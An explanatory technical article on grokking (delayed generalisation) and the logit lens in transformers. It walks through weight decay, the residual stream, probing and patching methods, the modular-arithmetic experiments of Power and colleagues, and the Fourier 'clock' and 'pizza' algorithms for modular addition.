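# Grokking and the logit lens: delayed generalisation and layer-by-layer readout of predictions in transformers

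## Training curves, weight decay and the residual stream

In grokking, a neural network fits its training data but starts to get unseen data right only after much more training. The logit lens is a method for inspecting transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. It converts the vector at a middle layer into scores over the model's vocabulary, as if that layer were the last. Both are standard topics in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

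Studies of grokking and uses of the logit lens both look for changes inside a model that its final output may not show. Grokking researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different moments of training, while users of the lens keep the weights fixed and compare layers within a single pass through the model. Test accuracy can stay near chance for thousands of training steps while a usable computation forms. Similarly, a one-word answer doesn't show at which layer that word became the most likely, or which other words were likelier in earlier layers.

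### Fitting a table

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, written together as θ. Supervised training uses examples that each pair an input x with its correct answer y. Before training, the researcher splits the examples into a training set, used to adjust the weights, and a test set (or held-out set), used only to measure how well the network does on inputs it was not trained on.

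The loss is a number for how wrong the network is. For tasks with a fixed list of possible answers the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Certainty in the right answer costs nothing, and a confident mistake costs a lot. The training loss is the average over the n training examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

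Here f_θ(x_i) is the network's output on the i-th input and ℓ is the loss on a single example. Gradient descent lowers this number step by step. It computes the gradient ∇L(θ), the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and moves all the weights a short way downhill:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of each update. One update is a training step, and most runs estimate the gradient for each step from a small batch of examples.

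Accuracy, the share of examples on which the network's top answer is right, is a coarser measure than loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes a network whose probability for the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example. Its test accuracy can still be zero if some wrong answer remains slightly more probable on each example, even though the cross-entropy has dropped from about 4.6 to 0.8. A flat accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that the network's predictions are not changing.

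In ordinary overfitting, performance on the training data keeps improving while performance on the test data gets worse, because the network is learning accidental features of the training examples. The textbook remedy is to stop training at that point, which would usually end the run before grokking occurs.

Many grokking experiments use small tasks for which the researchers know the exact rule. One such task is addition modulo 5, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 5. The whole task consists of 25 ordered pairs of inputs. In Zhao's example, the training set contains 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A network could store these as three unrelated facts, which would not determine its answer to 2 + 4. A network that computes remainders would output 1, even though that pair was not in the training set. The training loss can be zero in both cases, so researchers cannot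 use the training data alone to distinguish memorisation (storing the answers) from generalisation (getting unseen cases right).

A finite table also makes test failures easier to interpret. The training set is a random sample of the cells and the test set is all the others, so a change in the kind of data can't explain why a network fails on the test cells. The network fits the cells it was given without computing the rule that fills the rest.

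The delay in grokking is the number of training steps between fitting the training data and reaching a stated test accuracy. Zhao uses the ratio of the two times instead of the difference, and points out that the experimenter chooses the threshold. Requiring 99% rather than 95% can change the reported delay for the same run. Late improvement is not grokking if test accuracy rises alongside training accuracy, because the network is then just learning slowly.

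### Weight decay and parameter norm

Fitting the training data does not bring the weights to rest. The gradient of the loss becomes small, but the updates continue, and many runs include a further force. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step. One way to produce it is to add a penalty to the loss:

L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The parameter norm ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the weights, a measure of their overall size, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty is λθ, so the update becomes

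θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ)

With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, each weight loses a thousandth of its value per step. A weight that the loss gradient did nothing to maintain would be down to about 37% of its starting size after 1,000 steps. (Adam, a very common optimiser for transformers, rescales the gradient separately for each weight, and under that rescaling a penalty no longer amounts to uniform shrinking. The variant AdamW applies the shrinking directly.)

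A large network can fit a small training set in many ways, and many changes to its weights leave its training answers unchanged. Zhao describes late training as a slow drift through these weight settings. The loss gradient opposes any step that would worsen the fit, while weight decay reduces the weight norm. Training accuracy stays the same during this drift. If computing the general rule takes a smaller weight norm than memorising the training answers, the drift can move the network from memorisation to the rule. Zhao offers this as a schematic mechanism, not a complete theorem for deep networks. It leaves open how long the drift takes and whether a given run reaches the rule.

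### One token through a transformer

The logit lens was first used on decoder-only transformers, which predict each token in a text from the tokens before it. A tokeniser splits the text into these tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the prompt "She put the kettle on the", the last token is the second "the". The model starts from the vector for "the" in its embedding matrix, which contains one vector for each vocabulary entry. Many models add a vector that encodes the token's position. The result, h_0, is a list of d numbers that does not yet contain any information about the earlier words, such as "kettle".

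From here a stack of L blocks changes the vector only by adding to it:

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

The symbol h_l stands for the vector at this token's position as it enters block l, with l running from 0 to L − 1. F_l(h_l) is everything that block l computes and adds, and h_(l+1) is what the next block receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, work from the AI company Anthropic, call the running vector the residual stream. Writing out the recursion turns it into a plain sum:

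h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

The residual stream is a running total of the embedding and every block's output. It does no processing itself, and whatever a block adds stays there unless a later block cancels it.

Each block has an attention layer, which adds its output to the stream, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which takes the updated vector and adds its own output. Only the attention layer moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel. For the last "the", a head computes a query vector from this position and a key vector from each position up to and including this one. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, scales the results and turns them into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average another set of vectors, the values, and a final matrix maps the average back to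 d numbers. If the head gives "kettle" a large weight, some information about kettles is added to the stream at "the". F_l therefore also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, which the short formula leaves out.

The MLP handles one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, often four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to d numbers.

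Elhage and colleagues point out that, with this design, one could rotate the whole stream, correspondingly rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The 300th number in h_l therefore need not mean anything by itself, so researchers look for directions in the d-dimensional space instead.

After the last block comes the final normalisation. In its common form, layer normalisation, it subtracts the mean of the d numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. The unembedding matrix W_U has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and multiplying by it gives one score per token:

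z = W_U norm(h_L)

These scores are the logits. Softmax turns them into probabilities by p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). For three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. For the kettle prompt, a decent model should rank "stove" near the top.

Elhage and colleagues warn against taking the name "unembedding" to mean that W_U undoes the embedding. A model with no blocks, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, can at best predict what tends to follow that token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". If W_U undid the embedding, the model would return "Barack" instead, which would be a poor prediction.

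Because the final state is a sum, the unembedding matrix W_U can be applied to each term separately, as Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) observe in *Formulation*, a set of course notes. This turns each block's contribution, or the running total at any depth, into a list of scores over the vocabulary. The logit lens does this for the running total by applying the final normalisation and W_U to h_l for some l below L. Normalisation complicates the algebra because it divides by a quantity that depends on the whole vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, leave it out of their equations on the grounds that, for a given input, most of it folds into the neighbouring matrices and only a single scale factor remains. Training fitted W_U only to final states, so whether the intermediate scores mean anything has to be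 tested empirically.

### Circuits and the evidence for them

A circuit is the part of a network's weights and activations that carries out one identifiable computation. (Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, while the weights are the same for every input.) Barez and colleagues describe it as a piece of the network's computational graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, or directions that represent concepts, and the edges show what feeds into what. Zhao also requires the circuit to be sufficient to reproduce the behaviour under stated interventions. In a network trained on a table of sums, a memorising circuit would store individual answers and a generalising circuit would compute the rule. The definition allows one network to contain both.

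Methods for finding out what an internal state contains do not all support equally strong claims. The logit lens is a readout, which means it passes the state through components the model already has. It needs no labels or fitting, and it shows which tokens the model's output stage would score highest if it received that state directly. Later blocks may not use the information it reveals.

A trained probe is a small separate classifier. The researcher collects internal states, labels each with some property, such as the part of speech of the current word, and fits a map from state to label. In the linear case the map is ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the internal state, W and b are the fitted parameters, and g turns the result into a prediction. *Lenses* (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024), a set of course notes, points out that probing needs a separate probe for every layer and labels chosen in advance,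 while a lens reuses the model's prediction head. However, a probe can look for properties that don't correspond to any single vocabulary token.

High probe accuracy can be misleading. A probe for parts of speech may instead detect word frequency, which correlates with them, and a flexible enough probe can compute the property itself from other information in the activations. Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels as a control. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels is little evidence about the model. Passing this control still shows only that the information can be extracted.

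To learn whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, changing an internal state and measuring how the output changes. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value. If the behaviour collapses, it depended on that component, at least for the inputs tested.

Patching copies a state from one run into another. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and saves its states, then runs it on "The capital of Italy is" and overwrites the state at one layer and position with the saved French one. Say the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 4 in the French run, −4 in the Italian run and 2 in the patched run. The patch has then recovered 6 of the 8 points between the two runs, or three quarters. Steering replaces h_l with h_l + αv, where v is a direction thought to represent some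 concept and α sets the strength. The researcher then checks whether the output shifts as predicted.

Interventions support stronger claims than readouts or probes, but they can also mislead. Zhao notes that several redundant circuits may produce the same behaviour, so an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the component is unused. Patching or steering may also put the model in a state it would never reach on its own, and we may learn little from its response about how the model normally works. A successful patch shows that a state carries relevant information, but other states may carry it too.

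Any such finding is also specific to one layer of one checkpoint. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction identified at one checkpoint doesn't necessarily have a counterpart at another, and they compare this to the mismatch between layers that degrades the logit lens. An explanation that passes every ablation and patching test at step 10,000 may no longer hold at step 50,000 of the same run, even if the model gives the same answers at both.

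## The first experiments on delayed generalisation

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They were all at OpenAI when they did the work, and had presented a 2021 version at a workshop on mathematical reasoning. They proposed small algorithmic tasks as a test bed for theories of generalisation, partly because anyone could repeat the experiments on a single graphics card.

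### Filling in a table

A binary operation takes two inputs and returns one output, so a table can show every result. The table below uses four symbols, and four of its sixteen entries are missing. The entry in row x and column y is x ∘ y, where ∘ is the operation.

| x \ y | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | P | ? | Q | S |
| **Q** | Q | P | ? | R |
| **R** | R | S | P | ? |
| **S** | ? | Q | R | P |

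A reader can fill these gaps by noticing that each letter occurs once in every row. If P, Q, R and S stand for 1, 2, 3 and 4, the operation is division modulo 5. Q ∘ R is then 2 ÷ 3, which is 4, or S, because 3 × 4 = 12 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The table is equally consistent with subtraction modulo 4, with the letters standing for 0, 1, 3 and 2. Q ∘ R is then 1 − 3 = −2, which equals 2 modulo 4 and so is S again.

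Power and colleagues gave every number its own token, with no digits and no ordering, so the token for 12 had no built-in connection to the token for 13. A network could learn about a symbol only from the equations that contained it. It had no outside knowledge of arithmetic, so if it filled in hidden cells correctly, it must have picked up some regularity of the table.

The real tables were much larger. Nine of the twelve operations acted on numbers modulo 97. They included addition, subtraction, division, several polynomials such as x² + xy + y², and a hybrid that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even. The other three combined the 120 permutations of five objects. Each equation was a sequence of five tokens (x, the operation, y, an equals sign and the answer), and only the answer counted towards loss and accuracy. The network was a decoder-only transformer with two blocks,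 vectors of 128 numbers, four attention heads and about 400,000 weights outside the embeddings. The share of equations used for training varied between runs.

### A million steps of division

The best-known run used division modulo 97. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations, because the divisor cannot be zero, and half of them went into the training set. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy showed very little sign of generalisation until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it started to fall, so stopping at the first rise would have ended the run long before the model generalised.

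The delay was this long partly because Power and colleagues chose settings for this run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. They switched off weight decay and allowed a million steps, whereas most of their other experiments used AdamW with a weight decay of 1 and stopped after 100,000 steps. They saw late generalisation on all their operations, but mainly when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise within the allotted steps. With more data, the test curve followed the training curve more closely.

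They measured the effect of data most carefully on the composition of permutations, where the full table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 equations. When the training set contained 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point (144 equations) raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. Compounded over five points, that makes training five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tending to fall as the training set shrank, so almost all of the extra time came after the model had fit the training data.

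Over a range of training set sizes, the network always reached 100% test accuracy but took longer with less data. Normally, having less data also makes the final test performance worse. Below that range, the network did not reach 100% within the training steps allowed.

On the same permutation task, Power and colleagues compared regularisation methods, which are changes to training intended to favour solutions that generalise. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero also worked, but less well. Noise helped too, whether it came from small batches or from random perturbations of the weights or updates. Even without these methods, plain Adam on the full training set produced some generalisation when the share of training data was high. The learning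 rate had to lie within a window of about one order of magnitude.

The network never generalised on some operations. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, for example, it only memorised the training examples, even when they made up 95% of the table. It tended to need less data for operations where x ∘ y = y ∘ x than for similar ones without that symmetry. Power and colleagues suspected that this was partly an effect of the architecture, because a transformer can learn to disregard the order of its inputs by ignoring their position vectors.

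### What the experiments left open

These results established that grokking happens on many small synthetic tables, but they did not show why.

Power and colleagues conjectured that noise in training pushes the network towards flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely change it. They trained a set of networks on permutations until about half had generalised, then measured how sharply the loss rose around each network's final weights. Sharpness and test accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.80. That is a strong association, but we can't tell from a measurement at the end of training whether flatness causes generalisation or merely accompanies it. They also thought that part of weight decay's advantage came from favouring small weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, later turned this into a theory in which the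 general rule is slower to learn but more efficient than memorised answers. The algorithm behind the correct answers was unknown at the time, though researchers have since worked it out for modular addition.

A single network can memorise many exceptions to a rule and still apply the rule to equations it has not seen. In one experiment, Power and colleagues replaced the answers to some training equations with answers taken from other equations. The networks still reached 100% training accuracy, including on the wrong answers, and up to 1,000 such exceptions had little effect on test accuracy.

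### How sudden is the jump?

The published plot of the division run has a logarithmic step axis, so each tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width. Between steps 1,000 and 1,000,000, the flat stretch up to step 100,000 fills two thirds of the width, and the rise is squeezed into the last third. On a linear axis, the flat stretch would fill only the first tenth, and the rise could spread over most of the remaining 900,000 steps. The delay is real on either axis, but much of the impression of a sudden leap after a long wait comes from the logarithmic scale.

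To measure suddenness separately from delay, Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, fitted the same S-shaped curve to training and test accuracy:

A(t) = a · erf(s(t − t*)) + b

Here erf is the error function, a standard S-shaped curve, and a and b set its height. t* is the time when accuracy passes the halfway point, and s sets how steep the rise is. They tried this on a linear model and on a small MLP trained to classify strings of bits by whether they contained an odd or even number of ones. In both, the rise became gentler as the delay grew relative to the time needed for training accuracy to rise. Neither model is a transformer, but the slow climb in the division run fits the same pattern.

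Besides the accuracy threshold that fixes the length of the delay, there is a threshold inside accuracy itself, because each answer counts as simply right or wrong. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, worked out an extreme case of this, a linear model that learns to copy another linear model and gets credit for an answer when its squared error is below some ε. With a test loss of L, the test accuracy is

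A = erf(√(ε / 2L))

When the loss L is 100 times ε, accuracy is 8%. At 10 times ε it is 25%, at ε it is 68%, and at a quarter of ε it is 95%. Nothing special happens to the model as the loss passes ε. Grokking in this model means only that the training loss passes ε before the test loss does, and Levi and colleagues call it an artefact of the definition of accuracy.

I don't think this can be the whole story for the division run, though.

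In the linear model the test loss falls from the first step, but in the division run it rose for roughly 100,000 steps before it fell. A fixed threshold on a steadily improving quantity would not produce that reversal.

### Which observations survive retesting

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, varied depth, architecture, activation function and weight decay on addition modulo 97. They trained on 20% of the addition table (1,882 pairs) and defined the delay as the number of steps between 99% training accuracy and 99% test accuracy. In their reference run, a two-layer MLP fitted the training data by step 1,000 and reached 99% test accuracy at step 33,000. Its test accuracy then settled at about 99.35%, so the same run would have counted as a failure under a 99.5% threshold.

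They describe test accuracy during the delay before generalisation as near chance, but it was 19.9%, and guessing among 97 answers would give about 1%. The excess is probably because the MLP adds the vectors for the two inputs before doing anything else, so it must give a + b and b + a the same answer. With a fifth of all pairs in the training set, about a fifth of the test pairs appear there in reverse order, and the MLP can get those right by memorisation alone.

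Manir and Rupa found the delay in both MLPs and transformers, and for multiplication as well as addition, but its length varied widely. Of five runs of the two-layer MLP that differed only in their random seed, four had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalised when training stopped at step 400,000.

The strong influence of weight decay also holds up. These are the results for a four-layer MLP, with three runs at each setting:

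| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | none within 400,000 |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | did not fit the training data |

Manir and Rupa conclude that grokking needs a narrow range of weight decay. This fits the MLP, where doubling the best value stopped the network from learning even its training set. It fits the transformer less well, because every run grokked at every setting from 0.1 to 5.0, the largest value they tried. The failures at weak weight decay also depend on the step limit. Power and colleagues' division run used no weight decay and needed close to a million steps to grok.

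Comparisons of how quickly different kinds of network grok depend heavily on tuning. Manir and Rupa first found almost no difference, with mean delays of 45,600 steps for the MLP and 50,800 for the transformer. With the best weight decay for each, the means were 26,800 and 50,800, a ratio of 1.9, which they treat as the definitive comparison. Only the MLP's mean changed, which does not fit their explanation that the initial gap was small because of a poor setting for the transformer. The two networks also used different optimisers, so even the later figure does not isolate the effect of architecture.

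The effects of depth and activation function also depend on the other settings. At one setting, four-layer MLPs with the GELU activation, a smooth nonlinear function, failed in all five runs, while those with the simpler ReLU activation succeeded in two of five. The GELU networks never fitted their training data, so there was no delay to measure. With a wider network, a higher learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay, all five GELU runs grokked, about four times as fast as the ReLU networks.

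Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, used tuning to eliminate grokking on algorithmic tasks and to induce it on tasks with images, language and molecules. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, object that inducing it on such data required greatly enlarged initial weights. They regard grokking as an edge case with little direct bearing on practical training.

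Manir and Rupa kept the share of training data fixed, so they couldn't measure how the delay depends on it. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, varied it across 384 configurations of small MLPs on modular addition and division. Among the 297 runs that reached 95% test accuracy, the time taken to reach it was proportional to the share of training data raised to the power −2.04, so doubling the share cut the time to about a quarter. Raising the accuracy threshold from 85% to 99% changed the exponent only from −2.15 to −1.88.

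More data therefore shortens the wait in these networks too, and the choice of threshold does not explain the effect. Under Kataria's formula, each percentage point of data removed between 30% and 25% would add 7–8% to the training time, whereas Power and colleagues measured 40–50% on permutations. The tasks and networks differ. Kataria also trained no networks on less than 30% of a table, so the formula may break down near the minimum amount of data, where the delays are longest.

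## Modular addition and the Fourier algorithm

Power and colleagues showed that small transformers grok, but they did not know how the networks solved unseen equations. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the algorithm for addition modulo 113 from the weights of a trained network, then went back through the training run to see when it had formed.

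The transformer had one block, with four attention heads, an MLP with 512 neurons, 128-dimensional vectors and no layer normalisation. Its input was three tokens (a, b and an equals sign), and it gave its answer at the equals sign. The training set contained 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Each training step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch (a full pass through the training data). With AdamW and a weight decay of 1, the network quickly fitted the training pairs but reached nearly 100% test accuracy only after about 10,000 epochs.

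### Adding numbers by adding angles

Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The same method works for any modulus P. If the numbers 0 to P − 1 are spaced equally around a circle, each number corresponds to an angle, and two numbers can be added by adding their angles. A full turn returns to the same point, so the final angle gives the remainder of the sum after division by P.

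The numbers can also go around the circle in larger steps. At frequency k, each number is k/P of a turn beyond the previous one, so the number a is at angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/P. If P is prime, every number still has its own position, but its neighbours depend on the frequency.

In the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found, the embedding gives each input its coordinates on several of these circles, cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a). The attention layer and the MLP then combine the coordinates of the two inputs using the standard formulas for adding two angles, here x = w_k a and y = w_k b:

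cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The angle x + y is w_k(a+b), so these are the coordinates of the sum. Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c:

cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b)) sin(w_k c)

For a given c, cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are constants, so the network can store them in a weight matrix and compute cos(w_k(a + b − c)) with a matrix multiplication. This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of P, which means c is the right answer. The network adds up these cosines over its frequencies to get the logit for c.

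Take 3 + 4 modulo 5, where the answer is 2. At k = 1 the numbers are 72° apart. The number 3 is at 216°, with coordinates (−0.809, −0.588), and 4 is at 288°, with coordinates (0.309, −0.951). The two addition formulas give (−0.809, 0.588), which is the point at 144°, the place of the number 2. These are the scores for all five candidates:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
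| 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 3 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer has the highest score, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.309. At k = 2, the neighbours of 2 are 0 and 4, and 1 and 3 are on the far side of the circle. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives every wrong answer −0.5. If these scores were the logits, softmax would give the right answer a probability of 43% with k = 1 alone and 75% with both frequencies. Doubling the k = 1 scores would also raise the right answer's score to 2, but its probability would be only 64%, because the scores of 1 and 3 would double too.

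Modulo 113, wrong candidates can score much closer to the correct answer. At k = 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. The same candidate scores −0.990 at k = 35, so adding the scores at the two frequencies rules it out. A candidate that is off by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.962 at these frequencies, so another frequency, such as k = 52, is needed to lower its total.

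McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, calculated how many frequencies are enough if a network picks them at random and weights them equally. With modulus n and m frequencies, the right answer beats every rival by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

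For a modulus of n = 113, with δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough. A modulus ten times as large needs only six. The number of frequencies in the trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

### Finding the algorithm in the weights

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding matrix, treating each coordinate as a function of the input number. There are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113, because k and 113 − k describe the same wave. Only six were at all strong in the embedding, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies.

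The formulas for adding angles need products such as cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b). An attention head can compute products because it multiplies a value vector by an attention weight, and both can depend on the inputs. In this network, the weight each head gave to a was very close to

0.5 + α(cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b)) + β(sin(w_k a) − sin(w_k b))

for a single key frequency, with constants α and β. This formula explained 98–99% of the variance in each head, meaning the share of the variation across inputs that it reproduces. Two of the heads multiplied this weight by values containing waves of the same frequency, which gives the required products. The other two had opposite attention patterns that cancelled out, so together they only made the embedded waves larger. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay had kept the embedding small and that these heads compensated for it.

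The MLP's nonlinearity also helps form the products. For 433 of its 512 neurons, sines and cosines of one key frequency, together with products of two of them, explained more than 85% of the variance.

Two matrices turn the neurons' activations into logits. Nanda and colleagues multiplied these matrices and found that ten directions, one cosine and one sine direction for each key frequency, reproduced the product to within 0.55%. Along these directions, cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) explained 93–98% of the variance in the MLP activations. The MLP activations therefore already encode the angle of the sum, and the combined matrix converts it into logits.

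A weighted sum of the five cosines cos(w_k(a+b−c)) explained 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with this sum, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the other 5% did not help the network.

They also tested the account by intervening on the network:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
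| Keep only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies in the MLP | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP activations | 5.27 |

Without those ten directions, the network does worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers, which gives a loss of 4.73. Removing any single key frequency from the logits also raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. These tests show that the proposed components are necessary and sufficient for this network's answers.

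Four more runs with different random seeds produced the same algorithm, with three or four key frequencies that differed from run to run. Removing these frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They used their ablations to build two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually during training while test accuracy still looks flat.

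Restricted loss is the loss computed after keeping only the constant term and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies in the logits. It is low if the generalising circuit can solve the task by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only those waves from the logits. It is low if the network can still answer its training examples from memory, without the generalising circuit.

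| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat, high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | flat | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During memorisation, the network fits its training pairs without using the key frequencies. During circuit formation, its training answers stay correct but depend increasingly on the key frequencies. This change is visible in the rising excluded loss but not in the training or test loss.

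The test loss stays high because the memorising circuit still contributes to the logits, and its contributions don't help on unseen pairs. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, test accuracy rose earlier than in the complete network. So the network had a working method for addition before it removed the memorised material that was masking its output.

In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes the memorising circuit. The sum of the squared weights, which fell smoothly during circuit formation, now falls sharply, and the weights become concentrated in fewer frequencies. Nanda and colleagues argue that this happens because the complete Fourier circuit solves the task with smaller weights than the memorising circuit. The theory of circuit efficiency is based on the same idea.

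Nanda and colleagues conclude that the jump in test accuracy is the late result of a gradual change. The excluded loss supports this, since it rises for about 8,000 epochs before the test loss drops. However, the change speeds up once grokking begins, when the restricted loss and the sum of the squared weights both fall faster.

The measures also depend on hindsight, because Nanda and colleagues read the key frequencies off the finished network and then looked for them at earlier checkpoints. They mention a version that doesn't require knowing the key frequencies, which removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the highest excluded loss. This version still requires knowing that the network computes with frequencies. The measures also don't predict when test accuracy will jump. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), a paper on how networks learn modular addition, objects that the three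 phases describe training only at a high level and do not explain how optimisation produces them.

### When the delay appears

Without weight decay, Nanda and colleagues' network did not grok and its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the Fourier circuit never started to form. Power and colleagues' division run did grok without weight decay, but far more slowly. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay. All three runs grokked at dropout rates of both 0.2 and 0.5. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values never led to grokking.

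The amount of training data also mattered, as it had for Power and colleagues. The network grokked when trained on 30–50% of the table and generalised immediately with 60% or more, but with 10% or 20% it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. These boundaries shift with the size of the modulus. Modulo 53, the network never generalised with a weight decay of 1, but it grokked with a weight decay of 5. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a table of 53 × 53 pairs is easy to memorise, so stronger weight decay is needed to favour the general rule.

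Attempts to produce delayed generalisation modulo 401 failed. The network generalised immediately when trained on 20% or 30% of the pairs, and memorised without ever generalising when trained on 5% or 10%.

Nanda and colleagues report that every network that generalised when trained with weight decay used some version of the Fourier algorithm, though the algorithm described some networks less well than others. In a network trained on 80% of the table, they found only two key frequencies, and the cosine formula explained 64% of the variance in its logits, compared with 95% in the main network.

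### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change in architecture can lead to a different method of addition. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant, equal attention to every position. Both types placed the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy. Zhong and colleagues call the method described by Nanda and colleagues the "clock" and that of the constant-attention networks the "pizza".

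The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the positions of a and b on the circle, which gives the midpoint of the chord between them. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. The algorithm gets its name because these lines cut the disc into slices.

A midpoint can lie on either side of the centre, at an angle of w_k(a+b)/2 or directly opposite. Doubling the angle removes the ambiguity, because two opposite directions differ by half a turn and twice that is a full turn. The network can do this with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. Absolute values are easy to build from ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The pizza algorithm therefore doesn't need attention to multiply anything. Its score for a candidate c is

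|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| cos(w_k(a+b−c))

The clock's score is the same except that it lacks the first factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre. If a and b are on almost opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre, so scores that include this factor shrink towards zero for all the candidates.

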